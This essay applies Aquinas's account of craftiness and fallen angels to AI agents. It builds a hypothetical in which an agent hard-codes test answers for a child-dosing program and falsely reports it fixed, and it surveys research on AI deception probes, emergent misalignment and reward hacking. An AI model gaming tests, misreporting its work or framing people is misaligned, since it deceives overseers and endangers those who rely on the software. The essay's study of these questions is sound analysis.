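The end and the means can vary separately, so a person can pursue a bad end without deceit. Suppose an agent in Bristol in the 1760s works for a firm that trades in slaves. He tells investors how many captives died on the last voyage, pays the ship's suppliers when he promised, and would resign rather than sign a false customs form. The crews hold the captives by force, and nobody pretends otherwise. He is good at his job, and the firm makes more money every year.

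| | True means | Counterfeit means |
|---|---|---|
| Good end | The wife asks her husband's friend to talk to him: prudence in this affair | The wife forges a letter from the pension fund: craftiness |
| Bad end | The agent serves the slave traders honestly: false prudence | The swindler sells shares in a copper mine that does not exist: false prudence and craftiness |

In the table, "true" means are those that are not counterfeit. They need not be morally acceptable, and the agent's are not, since the agent's business depends on chains. Aquinas says in 55.4 that prudence thinks out right ways to a due end, and the agent has no due end.

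The agent is clever in Aristotle's sense, and Aristotle would call him a villain because his target is bad. But he is not crafty in the sense of 55.3, because craftiness requires a pretence somewhere in the means. An auditor could read the agent's letters for years without finding a false sentence, and he still would not know whether the firm ought to exist. If he discovered the wife's forgery, he would know that she had deceived her husband, but not why she did it.

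The swindler would still be crafty if he kept his methods but gave up his bad end, by sending all the teachers' money to a hospice. In practice it would be much harder for him to keep his end and give up deceit. The slave traders could work openly because they had ships, guns and the law on their side. The swindler has none of these, and the teachers would not give him their savings if he told them what he wanted the money for.

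## Fallen angels as high intelligence with a bad will

Aquinas can usually trace a human sin to something that interfered with the person's judgment, such as lust, anger or a bad habit. But he also believed in demons, who had no such excuse because they had superb minds and no bodies to distract them. In the Christian story, God created the angels good, and some, led by Lucifer, turned away from him and became demons. Aquinas discusses their fall in Questions 63 and 64 of the First Part of the *Summa*.

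Readers can follow the argument without believing in angels. Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, compares the case to modern philosophers' thought experiments. Medieval thinkers could know only through revelation that some angels fell, but they could ask without it whether such beings were able to choose badly. Aristotle would have thought it absurd that they could, because he held that bad people are in some sense ignorant of the good, and that purely intellectual beings are eternal and cannot go wrong.

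### How an angel knows

Human beings learn by reasoning from one thing to another. A student who knows the axioms of geometry still has to work out what the angles of a triangle add up to. According to Question 58, *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, angels never have to do this with anything they know by nature, because they see every conclusion as soon as they grasp the principle. They understand syllogisms but do not need them to find anything out. Freddoso, in *Angels and Demons*, asks us to imagine being such a creature and noticing that we are experts in mathematics and natural science without ever having taken a course or done an experiment.

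For Aquinas, angels also have no passions, such as anger, because passions need a bodily organ. An angel can rejoice or grieve only in the sense that its will accepts or resists something.

One limit on their knowledge is that they are not always considering everything they know. Aquinas distinguishes someone who has never learned geometry from a geometer who is thinking about something else. An angel can be like the geometer about natural things, but never like the person who has not learned. It can think of many things at once only if it grasps them under one concept.

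This limit seems too small to account for a rebellion. Hoffmann calls Aquinas an intellectualist, meaning someone who explains free action mainly by the intellect. On this view the will follows what the intellect judges best, so a bad choice requires a defect in thinking. But Hoffmann (2020) points out in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall* that most intellectualists also assumed that angels were infallible until they sinned, which makes it hard to say where the defect came from.

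### Willing things as good

In I-II 8.1, part of *The Objects of the Will*, Aquinas also argues that nobody can will anything without seeing it as good in some way. He reasons that an appetite is an inclination, and things incline only towards what suits them. A plant grows towards the light without any idea of light, but a person wants a thing as he conceives it, so it need not be good in reality.

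"Good" here means whatever seems worth having, so Aquinas is not saying that everybody means well. *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* (Hoffmann and Michon, 2017) gives the example of an alcoholic who sees abstinence as bad and drinking too much as good. The will responds to what seems bad by avoiding it.

Aquinas argues in 63.4 that no demon is evil by nature, against the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who had written about a class of naturally crafty demons. Aquinas reasons that anything with an intellect naturally inclines to good in general, so it cannot also naturally incline to evil. A fox is sly by nature, but this is not a fault because the fox is only looking for food. The demons' deceitfulness is a fault because it comes from their own will.

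But if even Lucifer wanted something good, he is harder to blame. In *What can angels teach us about free will*, from the Catholic University of America, Hoffmann asks how Lucifer can deserve blame for desiring what he thought was best.

### Sin without ignorance

Aquinas gives his main answer in the fourth reply of 63.1, in *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*. He says people sin mortally in two ways, one of which is to choose something bad in itself, as an adulterer does. Passion or habit makes the particular act seem good to him, whatever he believes about adultery in general. An angel that has not yet sinned has no such passion or habit.

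Other people choose something good but ignore the rule that should govern the choice. Aquinas's example is someone who prays without heeding the order established by the Church. He says this kind of sin does not require ignorance, only a failure to consider what one ought to consider.

Aquinas says the angel went wrong by seeking his own good without subordinating it to God's will. He is like a violinist who plays a passage beautifully but so loudly that nobody can hear the oboe's solo. She knows the conductor told her to play softly, and wrote it in her part, but she is thinking about how well she sounds. Playing well is a true good, and she plays the right notes. Her fault is that she does not measure her playing by the instruction.

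A will can therefore go wrong by treating a lesser good as the highest good, even if it never mistakes something worthless for a good.

Aquinas was more willing to speak of a mistake in his first major work, excerpted as *On Fallen Angels*. There he says that something may be right to choose under one condition but not when all the conditions are considered, and that angels can err in this way. The French theologian Henri de Lubac, in a chapter of *Surnaturel* translated in Church Life Journal, compares this with the *Summa contra Gentiles*, written about five years later. In that work, Aquinas says that the fallen angel did not judge anything good that was not good, but failed to consider the higher good to which he should have related his own. De Lubac thinks the two solutions are essentially the same. I think the later one is better, because an infallible mind cannot easily err but can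 know something without thinking of it.

### What the devil wanted

Demons have no desire for food, sex or money, which are useless to a being without a body. According to 63.2, the only sins they are themselves inclined to are pride and envy. A spiritual being wants spiritual goods, and wanting these is wrong only if the being disregards the rule of a superior. Aquinas uses "pride" to mean refusing to submit to a superior when submission is due. Envy followed from pride, because Lucifer wanted an excellence that belonged to him alone and so resented excellence in anyone else.

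In 63.3, Aquinas says that the devil wanted to be like God but not to be God's equal, because the devil knew that equality was impossible. Aquinas also argues that nothing wants to become a higher kind of thing, because it would have to stop existing as what it is. His example is a donkey, which does not want to be a horse.

Aquinas offers two accounts of the likeness to God the devil wanted. The devil may have settled for the happiness he could reach by his own natural powers and turned away from the greater happiness that God gives by grace. Or he may have wanted the greater happiness, but by his own power and not as a gift. Anselm, an earlier theologian, had said the devil sought what he would have received if he had stood firm.

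Aquinas says that the two accounts more or less coincide, because in both the devil wanted to have final happiness by his own power, which belongs only to God. So Lucifer's end was wrong even on the second account, where he seems to have only chosen the wrong way to reach the right end. Independence was part of what he wanted as well as his method of getting it.

Freddoso does not find this sin very hard to understand. He thinks Lucifer was so impressed by his own splendour that he saw God's offer of friendship as a demand for servitude, and that many people have felt a similar fear that God would swallow them up. This helps explain what attracted Lucifer, but people who feel this way are often frightened or do not know what they would be giving up, and an angel had neither excuse.

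### What the demons still know

The demons' sin did little damage to their intelligence. Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of knowledge in the first article of *The Punishment Of The Demons* (64.1). Natural knowledge, which includes everything an angel knows about the created world, remains whole, because an angel's mind has no parts that could be removed as punishment, the way a man's hand can be cut off. The demons keep some of the knowledge that God reveals, but less of it than the good angels have. They have lost all of the knowledge that produces love of God, which belongs to the gift of wisdom.

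Because of this loss they make some mistakes. A demon looking at a corpse is never wrong about its natural properties, but he may conclude that the dead man will not rise again. A good angel would not judge the matter without allowing for what God might do. Aquinas also says the demons did not fully understand who Christ was, since they would never have brought about the crucifixion if they had.

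Aristotle claimed that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action, but the demons are deceived about less than this might suggest. They can confess that Christ is the "holy one of God", although Aquinas says they believe unwillingly, because the evidence compels them. Their bad will keeps them from knowing some truths about God's plans but none about how the natural world works, which is the knowledge most schemes require.

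### Why the demons do not repent

In 64.2, Aquinas argues that the fallen angels cannot change their minds, despite their intelligence and the failure of their rebellion. He attributes this to the nature of an angel rather than to the seriousness of the sin. A man who has decided to sell his house may think about the garden the next morning and decide to keep it. His will can change because his reason moves from one consideration to another. An angel grasps things as firmly as we grasp first principles, such as that a whole is greater than its part, and its will is just as firm. Before choosing, an angel can go either way, but afterwards good and fallen angels alike hold to their choice for ever.

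Aquinas holds that the devil can still be proud. An objector says he can't, since he has no hope of the excellence he wanted. Aquinas replies that the devil still wants it, just as a man who has lost the power to commit a murder may still wish he could. The devil is sorry, but only about being punished.

*The Angelic Will*, a chapter by the twentieth-century Thomist Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, explains the devil's fixed will by his perfect foresight. If we told the devil that he had not foreseen some consequence, he would answer, "Surely I foresaw it." He has no reason to reconsider because he foresaw everything. An angel also sees end and means in one glance, so it cannot go wrong about the means unless it has already gone wrong about the end. It therefore cannot have a minor fault, such as being too fond of oysters, while its end remains right.

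If Lucifer foresaw everything his choice involved, he seems to have considered the rule, which Aquinas says he failed to do. If he did leave something out, he could apparently think of it later and change his mind. A Thomist can reply that Lucifer knew the rule and the consequences but did not let the rule govern his choice. That removes the contradiction, but then his will has to stay fixed because angels choose firmly, and Aquinas supports this firmness mainly by analogy with how they know.

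Scotus, who held that the will can reject what the intellect knows, did not think the first sin was irrevocable. In his view, the demons could have repented after each of several sins, until God stopped giving them the grace to do so. This avoids the difficulty about foresight, but it makes God's decision the reason they never improve.

### Can we speak of a "prudence of the devil"?

In II-II 55.1, an objector argues that prudence of the flesh should not count as a sin, because the world, the flesh and the devil all tempt us, yet nobody lists a prudence of the devil among the sins. In the third reply (New Advent translation), Aquinas first accepts that we do not speak of a "prudence of the devil". Prudence directs a person to some end, and the flesh and the world tempt us by offering ends, such as pleasure and money. The devil tempts us by suggestion, persuading us to want things without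 being one of the things we want.

Aquinas's second answer allows the phrase "prudence of the devil", because it matches a kind of prudence to each of the three temptations. This kind would make superiority its end, and humans as well as demons can have it.

Aquinas's hesitation therefore concerns how to name human sins and does not show that he doubted the devil's ability to plan. Neither answer settles whether the devil himself has a kind of prudence. False prudence, as Aquinas defines it, would describe the devil fairly well, because he arranges suitable means to a last end that only appears good. The fit is imperfect because prudence includes counsel, and angels do not inquire step by step. Aristotle's vocabulary needs less adjustment, since the demons can still hit their targets and the targets are bad, so they have cleverness in the form of villainy.

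Demons are also crafty. Aquinas says that a demon sometimes tells the truth to deceive, much as the wife could have frightened her husband with a letter containing only true sentences. Such craftiness is hard to reconcile with his claim in 55.8 that proud people avoid fraud because they prefer to act openly, since the devil is as proud as anyone could be. The devil also has no interest in money, so envy better explains his tricks. Aquinas says that demons enjoy even human lust, though they have no such desire themselves, because it harms people.

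### Why did some angels ignore the rule?

Two angels could know the rule equally well, yet one could accept happiness as a gift while the other insists on getting it for himself. Aquinas explains the second angel's choice by saying that he did not consider the rule, but this leaves open why he did not. If something beyond his control kept it out of his mind, he was not to blame. If he was already to blame for ignoring it, that was an earlier sin, and we have to explain that one instead.

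In *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*, Barnwell concludes that the failure to consider the rule must be voluntary but not yet blameworthy. Aquinas tries to meet this condition by denying that the will always has to attend to the rule. In *De Malo*, his disputed questions on evil, he compares the will to a carpenter who does not keep his ruler in his hand all day and does nothing wrong until he cuts without measuring. The philosopher Jacques Maritain thought this one of Aquinas's most original discoveries, but Barnwell argues that it fails.

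Steven Jensen raised five objections to Barnwell's criticism, and Barnwell answered him in *The Root of Sin is Still Undiscovered* (2019). Jensen then argued in *A Case Study* (2019) that the sinner lacks the rule for his action but has another rule, that if he makes a choice, he must have the first rule at hand. He also knows that he might not have it. Likewise, a carpenter who picks up his saw knows that he should measure before he cuts and that he may not have done so. This makes it easier to see why we blame the sinner, but it doesn't explain why one carpenter cuts without measuring while another stops to measure.

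The best Thomist reply is that this last question has no complete answer. Hoffmann, in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, argues that all the angels acted for reasons, but that we cannot fully explain why some acted for an inadequate reason and others for an adequate one. What an angel knows does not settle how it will use that knowledge, because that is up to its will. Hoffmann and Michon describe an army physician who must either stay with her patients or go where the army needs her more. She has a reason for either choice, but she may have no reason that makes one right *rather than* the other. They say that if we insist on such a reason for every choice, we give up the idea that she could have done either.

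But the physician's case is easier to explain than Lucifer's. She may be unable to rank her two ends, and a sensible person could defend either choice. Lucifer knew that God's good was greater than his own. His choice looks reasonable only while he leaves that out of consideration, so the physician's example cannot replace the explanation that he failed to consider the rule. The Thomist can explain how a bad choice was possible and what Lucifer saw in it, but not why he made it when other angels did not.

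Other medieval theories left the same gap. Hoffmann finds that the thinkers he studies, from Anselm to the early fourteenth century, all came to think that a perverse choice has no ultimate explanation. Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught in Paris after Aquinas, came closer to supplying one by arguing that the object an angel has in mind causes its choice. But the angels did not control what they knew, and Hoffmann thinks Godfrey never explained how they could then have controlled what they chose.

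## Can a machine be crafty?

Aquinas could call demons crafty in the full sense because he believed they had intellects and wills, though no bodies. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as editing files and running other software. It also does clever things without a living body, but people disagree about whether it has an intellect or a will.

Suppose a clinic uses a program that calculates doses of a fever medicine from children's weights, and for some children it calculates doses that are too high. A developer tells an AI agent to make the program pass its forty tests, each of which enters a weight and checks the resulting dose. The agent gets thirty-seven tests to pass but cannot find why the other three fail. It adds code that recognises the weights in those three tests and returns the expected doses. Then it reports that all forty tests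 pass and that the calculation is fixed. The tests do pass, but the calculation is not fixed, and some children still get the wrong dose.

If a human contractor had done this, Aquinas would have called the false claim guile and the extra lines fraud, since fraud is deception by deeds.

### What craftiness requires

For Aquinas, craftiness requires an end, deliberation about how to reach it, counterfeit means, awareness that the means are counterfeit, and a will that deserves blame. His definition in II-II 55.3 mentions the end and the counterfeit means. The same Article quotes a proverb in which the crafty man "doth all things with counsel" (New Advent's translation), and Aquinas agrees that craftiness takes counsel. The last two conditions are implicit. In 55.4 he speaks of a "purpose of deceiving", which nobody can have while believing what they say, and he counts craftiness as a sin, and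 sin requires a will.

An AI agent has an end at least in the loose sense in which Aquinas gives one to an arrow, which flies to the target because an archer aimed it. It is harder to show that the agent steers itself towards anything. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The paper's case study compared the routes a language model took to a goal on a grid with the best possible routes. The model did worse as the grids got harder, but its performance changed little when the grids were altered in ways that kept the difficulty the same. A system that steers itself would behave like this, and repeating memorised moves probably would not produce the same results. If the clinic's agent likewise tries another way to make the tests pass whenever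 an attempt fails, it literally has an end, provided that having an end does not require understanding it as good.

The closest case in Aquinas to a deliberating machine is a hound tracking a stag, which an objector describes in New Advent's *Question 13. Choice*. When the road splits three ways, the hound sniffs the first two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that it reasons or chooses. The clinic's agent looks more like a deliberator than the hound does, because it may write out several options, such as asking for help, deleting the tests or storing the answers, and compare them before it acts. Aquinas would still say that it only behaves as if it deliberates, since he thinks that reasoning with general concepts takes an immaterial intellect. Someone who thinks that comparing options in this way is deliberation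 will say that the agent literally deliberates.

The means are literally false, because the stored answers make a broken calculation look sound. But a stick insect also looks like a twig without pretending to be one. Whether the stored answers are a pretence depends on whether the agent in some sense knows that they do not fix the calculation.

Researchers who study honesty in language models have had to find a proxy for what a model knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. The developer could therefore show the new code to other copies of the same model, with no tests to pass, and ask them whether the calculation works. By this standard, the agent's report was a lie if they consistently answer that it doesn't work, and a mistake if they answer that it does.

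*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to be cautious about such a check. What a language model appears to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The copies might answer as a careful reviewer would, while the original agent wrote as a contractor with a deadline would. In that case, there may be no single belief for the report to contradict. So the agent can meet the awareness condition in its behaviour, but it is uncertain whether it meets it in any stronger sense.

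If Aquinas is right about the will, the agent fails the last condition altogether. He holds that choice is an act of the will, and that the will is free because reason can find something lacking in any good short of complete happiness, and so can see it as something to refuse. He says animals have no such freedom, and claims as evidence that all animals of one kind always act in the same way. This is a poor test. Hounds differ, and copies of one AI model may fake the tests on one attempt and admit failure on the next, partly because the software usually picks its words with an element of chance. Variation alone doesn't show that something chooses, since dice rolls also vary.

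### Four versions of the faked test

In an honest version of the example, the agent fixes the calculation or reports that three tests still fail. The developer may be disappointed, but the agent is not at fault, because its goal is a program that gives the right doses and it uses no false means.

In another version, only the means are false. The agent has fixed the calculation, but one test has a typo and checks for the wrong dose, and the clinic's system blocks any program that fails a test. The agent adds a line that returns the wrong dose only during that test, and reports that everything is in order. Every child gets the right dose. This has the pattern of craftiness, like the forged letter from the pension fund. The trick serves a good end, but it leaves the developer with a false belief about her tests that may mislead her later.

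The goal can also be wrong without any deceit. Suppose the agent aims to make every test pass, whatever happens to the doses. It deletes the three failing tests and openly records the deletion in the log. This is false prudence, because the agent finds efficient means to something that only looks like the good the clinic needs.

The original version has both faults. Storing three answers does nothing to correct the doses, whereas the forged letter did get the husband to a doctor. Storing the answers can only produce a set of passes or satisfy the developer, so the agent was not cheating to reach a good end.

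Arguably, the agent did exactly what the developer asked, since she told it to make the program pass its tests. Passing tests is a harmless goal, and when a program passes honestly, the result is evidence that it works. Storing the answers makes the result worthless as evidence. Still, the developer asked for a substitute for what she wanted, which partly explains the agent's wrong goal.

### No intellect and no will

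The philosopher Jagannathan would deny that the agent has any of these faults. In an essay in Public Discourse (2024), he describes teaching a seminar on Aquinas's angels alongside classic papers on artificial intelligence. He was already sceptical about AI, but he worried that his scepticism was only a prejudice in favour of creatures like us. Studying angels helped him answer this worry, because Aquinas attributes minds to them even though they have no bodies, so his standard for having a mind cannot be biological.

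Jagannathan takes the standard to be freedom from material limitation, which involves both an intellect that can grasp the nature of anything intelligible, beyond the particular things the senses present, and a will that directs a creature's life towards goals it sets for itself. He argues that a language model has neither, because it recombines what people have written without trying to understand the world, and has no purposes of its own. He compares its output to an echo in a cave, which does not mean that the rocks are speaking.

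If Jagannathan is right, the agent did not lie. As Viebahn explains in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers widely accept that a liar must assert something he disbelieves, and on Jagannathan's view the agent neither asserted nor disbelieved anything. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds means understanding causes, and that nobody can perform a speech act such as asserting without understanding other minds.

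Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions that several theories set for representing the world. Meeting them would not give the models a will, but it would make the comparison with an echo too simple.

Tabaczek argues that an AI system is an artefact, a sophisticated collection of parts, and that its goals come from outside it. He calls this kind of goal-directedness "teleonomy", a biologist's term for behaviour that a running program directs towards a goal. Some systems may develop goals that nobody wrote into them, but Tabaczek replies that these goals still derive from principles the engineers introduced, and so do not belong to the system by nature.

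Tabaczek does leave room for an artificial counterpart of virtue in what he calls weak AI, meaning machines that appear to have some or all of a person's mental powers but lack consciousness. His example is a medical system that has information about a particular patient and the conditions of her flourishing, and chooses a sound therapy. He suggests such a system could have "machine prudence", provided people define the term carefully and distinguish it from human prudence. He compares this to philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between acting in accordance with virtue and acting *from* virtue. If the swindler kept his promises only to win the teachers' trust, he acted in accordance with honesty but not from it. By the same reasoning, one could say the clinic's agent acted in accordance with craftiness but not from it, although Tabaczek does not discuss vices.

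Jagannathan's claim that we set our own goals goes further than Aquinas does. In I-II 13, Aquinas says that nobody chooses the last end and people want happiness by necessity. A goal that comes from outside therefore does not by itself show that a machine lacks a will. The stronger argument against a machine having a will is that a will can pursue or refuse any particular good that reason presents, and nobody has shown that an AI agent can do this, though it is hard to say what would show it.

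Suppose that nobody wanted the agent to deceive. The company that trained it had tried to make it honest, and the developer wanted working software. On this first view, the false report is a defect and involves no craftiness. That is consistent, but the view also holds that the agent only repeats what people have said, and nobody had ever claimed that this calculation was fixed. The claim was also just what the developer hoped to read. Jagannathan could answer that the model had processed many reports of the same form. That explains the wording fairly well, but it explains less well why the agent also wrote code that made the report look true.

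### The makers and the users

Jagannathan's practical reason for denying that these systems have minds is that he wants people to hold their creators accountable. He returns to the subject in a second essay, published in part by Anglican Ink as *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, after readers asked him whether there was something demonic about AI. He uses demons to explain how vulnerable human thinking is to manipulation, not what an AI system is.

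In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV also directs attention to people. He writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, do not judge good and evil, and bear no responsibility for consequences. But he argues that technology takes on the traits of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, and so is not neutral. In his view, a tool embodies priorities through what it is built to measure, ignore and optimise. He therefore asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from design to use, and says developers bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility.

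Aquinas's example of the arrow suggests the same conclusion. He says that the power of a mover appears in the movement of the thing it moves, so an arrow flies as if it had reason because the archer has reason. If it hits a passer-by, we blame the archer. In the clinic's case, several people may be to blame. The company that trained the agent may have rewarded it for passing tests because passes are easy to count, the developer accepted the report without reading the code, and perhaps the clinic's manager had refused to pay for a second check. Each of them could have acted differently, and none can pass the responsibility to a program.

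This works best when somebody intended the deceit. If a contractor tells an agent to fake the results so that he can collect his fee, the contractor is crafty and the agent is his instrument, like the doctored weight on a grocer's scales. But Aquinas uses "craftiness" for thinking out counterfeit means, and if nobody intended the deceit, nobody did that. The makers may still be at fault. Aquinas includes thoughtlessness and negligence among the vices that come from lacking what prudence needs, and a company that rewards an agent for passing tests without checking how it passes them may well have both. In that case the agent's behaviour has the pattern of craftiness, though its makers have different faults.

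Leo XIV himself describes why an AI system's character can differ from its makers'. He says that developers "cultivate" current AI systems more than they build them, because they create a framework in which the system grows and do not design every detail. Nobody fully understands the resulting internal processes, and he admits that this makes it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors. His claim that technology takes on its makers' characteristics is therefore plausible for their priorities but not for their vices. Honest engineers can produce an agent that fakes its results if they measure the wrong thing.

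The breeder is still responsible for the dogs, and more so once he has seen them bite. Likewise, if the company learns that its agent fakes test results and continues to advertise it as reliable, the company's managers have both the knowledge and the deceptive purpose that craftiness requires. They are then crafty towards their customers, whether or not the agent itself is crafty.

### Clocks, foxes and functions

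Aquinas sometimes uses words for practical reason to describe things he thinks lack reason. In his reply about the hound, he mentions clocks and other machines, whose orderly movements show the reason of the people who made them. He says that nature is related to God's art as artificial things are to human art. For this reason, certain animals are called prudent or sagacious, although they neither reason nor choose.

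*Approaching Other Animals with Caution* finds a more generous view of animals in this part of the *Summa*, one in which they have forms of intention, deliberation and choice that are analogous to ours but non-rational and only imperfectly voluntary. But in I-II 6.2, *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*, an objector quotes the eighth-century theologian John Damascene as saying that voluntary acts lead to praise and blame. Aquinas answers that praise and blame belong only to perfectly voluntary acts, which animals cannot perform. So we can truly call a fox sly without blaming it.

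"Crafty" could describe an AI agent in the same way, without implying blame. But the comparison with clocks needs one change, because a clockmaker designs a clock to keep good time, whereas nobody designed the clinic's agent to fake its tests. If the agent's behaviour shows an order that its makers did not intend, that order must have another source.

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines simplified versions of belief and desire by the jobs that internal states do. Belief-like states have the job of matching how things are, and desire-like states have the job of steering behaviour towards some outcome. The two must combine flexibly, so that the same belief-like state leads to different behaviour when the desire-like state changes. A table fails this requirement, but a thermostat just meets it, because it has a temperature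 reading and a target that someone can set independently of the reading. A state may get its job from a designer's intention or from having proved useful in training. A system can therefore have purposes that nobody meant it to have, roughly as a fox does.

With these two notions he defines strategic deception. A system strategically deceives someone when all of the following hold:

1. Its behaviour causes that person to believe something false.
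2. The system has a belief-like state to the contrary.
3. It behaves this way because it has a desire-like state aimed at the person's false belief, and a belief-like state that this behaviour will produce it.

A thermostat cannot deceive anyone strategically, because none of its states are about what others believe. The definition keeps simplified versions of Aquinas's end and awareness but leaves out the will.

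Thormann contrasts his definition with others based only on behaviour. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. He defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone away from what she would believe with the relevant information and time to think. Thormann objects that this includes honest mistakes. A woman whose phone shows the wrong date may convince a friend that Monday is Tuesday, but nobody would say that she deceived him. Tarsney's broad standard is still useful to a clinic deciding whether to trust a report, because a child gets the wrong dose whether the agent was deceptive or confused. It is much less useful for deciding whether the agent was crafty.

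The functional definition has its own critics. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that it is tempting to weaken the definition of lying until AI systems can lie without the mental states that traditional accounts require. If we weaken it enough, we learn nothing by finding that a system meets it. Thormann's definition is demanding enough to avoid this problem, but that also makes it hard to show that any current system meets it. He reviews experiments in which researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true or what a character in a story believed. The probes did well, but he concludes that it is still unclear whether these internal states guide deceptive behaviour in the way his definition requires.

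Probes that look for lies can also miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available language models and found that some reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false. The clinic's agent could do the same by leaving out its second claim and reporting only that all forty tests pass. Aquinas likewise says that demons sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive.

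The functional account handles the unintended case better than the other two because it can explain the fit between the faked code and the report without calling it an accident or assuming that somebody planned it. If training rewarded the agent for passing tests, and states that track what a developer will believe helped it pass, the agent may have acquired those states even though everyone involved wanted it to be honest. This description assigns no blame, so it does not reduce the responsibility of the company or the developer.

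It also gives the developer something to investigate. Thormann separates strategic deception from fixed reactions, such as an opossum playing dead whenever it is frightened. The developer could run the agent many times on the same broken program, so that in some runs it learns that nobody will look at the code and in others that a senior engineer will read every line. If it stores the three answers in plain view each time, its behaviour is more like the opossum's, and an ordinary code review will catch it. If it stores them openly when nobody will look, but spreads them through a table with a harmless name when the engineer will, it is adjusting its means to what a particular reader would notice. "Crafty" would then be a fair description of how it works, and the developer could no longer rely on reading the code.

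## What tests of AI systems show about cheating and wrong aims

Researchers have tested real AI systems much as the clinic's developer could test her agent. Many of these tests count how often a system cheats, but a count alone does not show whether the system has a wrong end, uses false means, or both.

### Insecure code and the classroom

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved language models on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the retrained models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely downloadable Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow fault leads to bad behavior in areas the training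 did not cover.

Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, such as for a class on security. The code in those examples was just as insecure and only its apparent purpose differed, so insecure code alone does not explain the harmful answers.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison with GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1. On the original questions, models trained on the classroom examples almost never gave harmful answers, while models trained on plain insecure code gave them more often. But when the researchers put the questions in a classroom setting like the one in the training examples, GPT-4.1 misbehaved on some of them, though GPT-4o did not. The classroom purpose in the training examples may not have prevented GPT-4.1's misconduct, but only limited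 it to classroom settings.

A related experiment, reported in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), involved no retraining. Researchers put eight harmful answers into a model's prompt and then asked it a different question. They kept the wording and order of the answers the same, but presented them either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents. When the answers were about money, 32.4% of the model's scored responses were misaligned after the demonstrations, compared with 0.7% after the documents. The researchers collected 640 responses in each condition.

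Other attempts have found much less misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one study that found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and another in which the rate stayed well under 1%. In the second study, models trained on classroom examples were also measurably worse than untrained ones, so the control does not always eliminate the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce misalignment through narrow training, but the results depended on details as small as the length of the training answers.

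In Aquinas's terms, the training examples show false means, because the code looks sound and the assistant does not disclose the code's faults. The models' later answers are harder to classify. An openly vicious reply to a harmless question involves no pretence, so it is not crafty, and it does not obviously benefit the model. To show that a system has a wrong end, researchers need to see it adjust its behaviour to reach some result, which they cannot see in a single reply.

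### Cheating on tests, with and without permission

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to other misconduct, including sabotage of safety research. They had trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, on tasks where a model could get a high score without solving the problem. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

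Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail, along with hints about how to cheat. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it was cheating on nearly every problem by the end.

Jose and Stastny then tested for misconduct in other settings. In one scenario, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It reads in emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can invent an offence and blame a colleague. They combined this test with several others into a single misconduct score. The score rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

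In some runs, the prompt added that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The models in these runs also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

Permission changes what the model is doing. Faked passes don't deceive a developer who has invited them, so the means are no longer counterfeit. Similarly, a guest who marks the cards at a magicians' party, where everyone expects it, commits no fraud. But the remedy may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested.

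Before the training began, Jose and Stastny also tried to make the model approve of cheating. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards its answers favoured cheating, even when challenged, but they were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. When it learned to cheat without permission in the prompt, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

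The cheating model's behaviour at least fits the pattern of both faults Aquinas describes. On the coding problems, it aims to pass rather than to write working programs, and it passes by faking. If it frames a colleague, it uses fabricated evidence to expand its own trading programme. The framing case is weaker evidence that the model has an end of its own, because the scenario supplies both a motive and an opportunity.

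Cheating can also spread from small matters to serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models were trained on examples of cheating that did little harm, and their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks had a similar structure, so this was a smaller change in behaviour than going from cheating on coding tests to framing a colleague.

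### Are vices connected?

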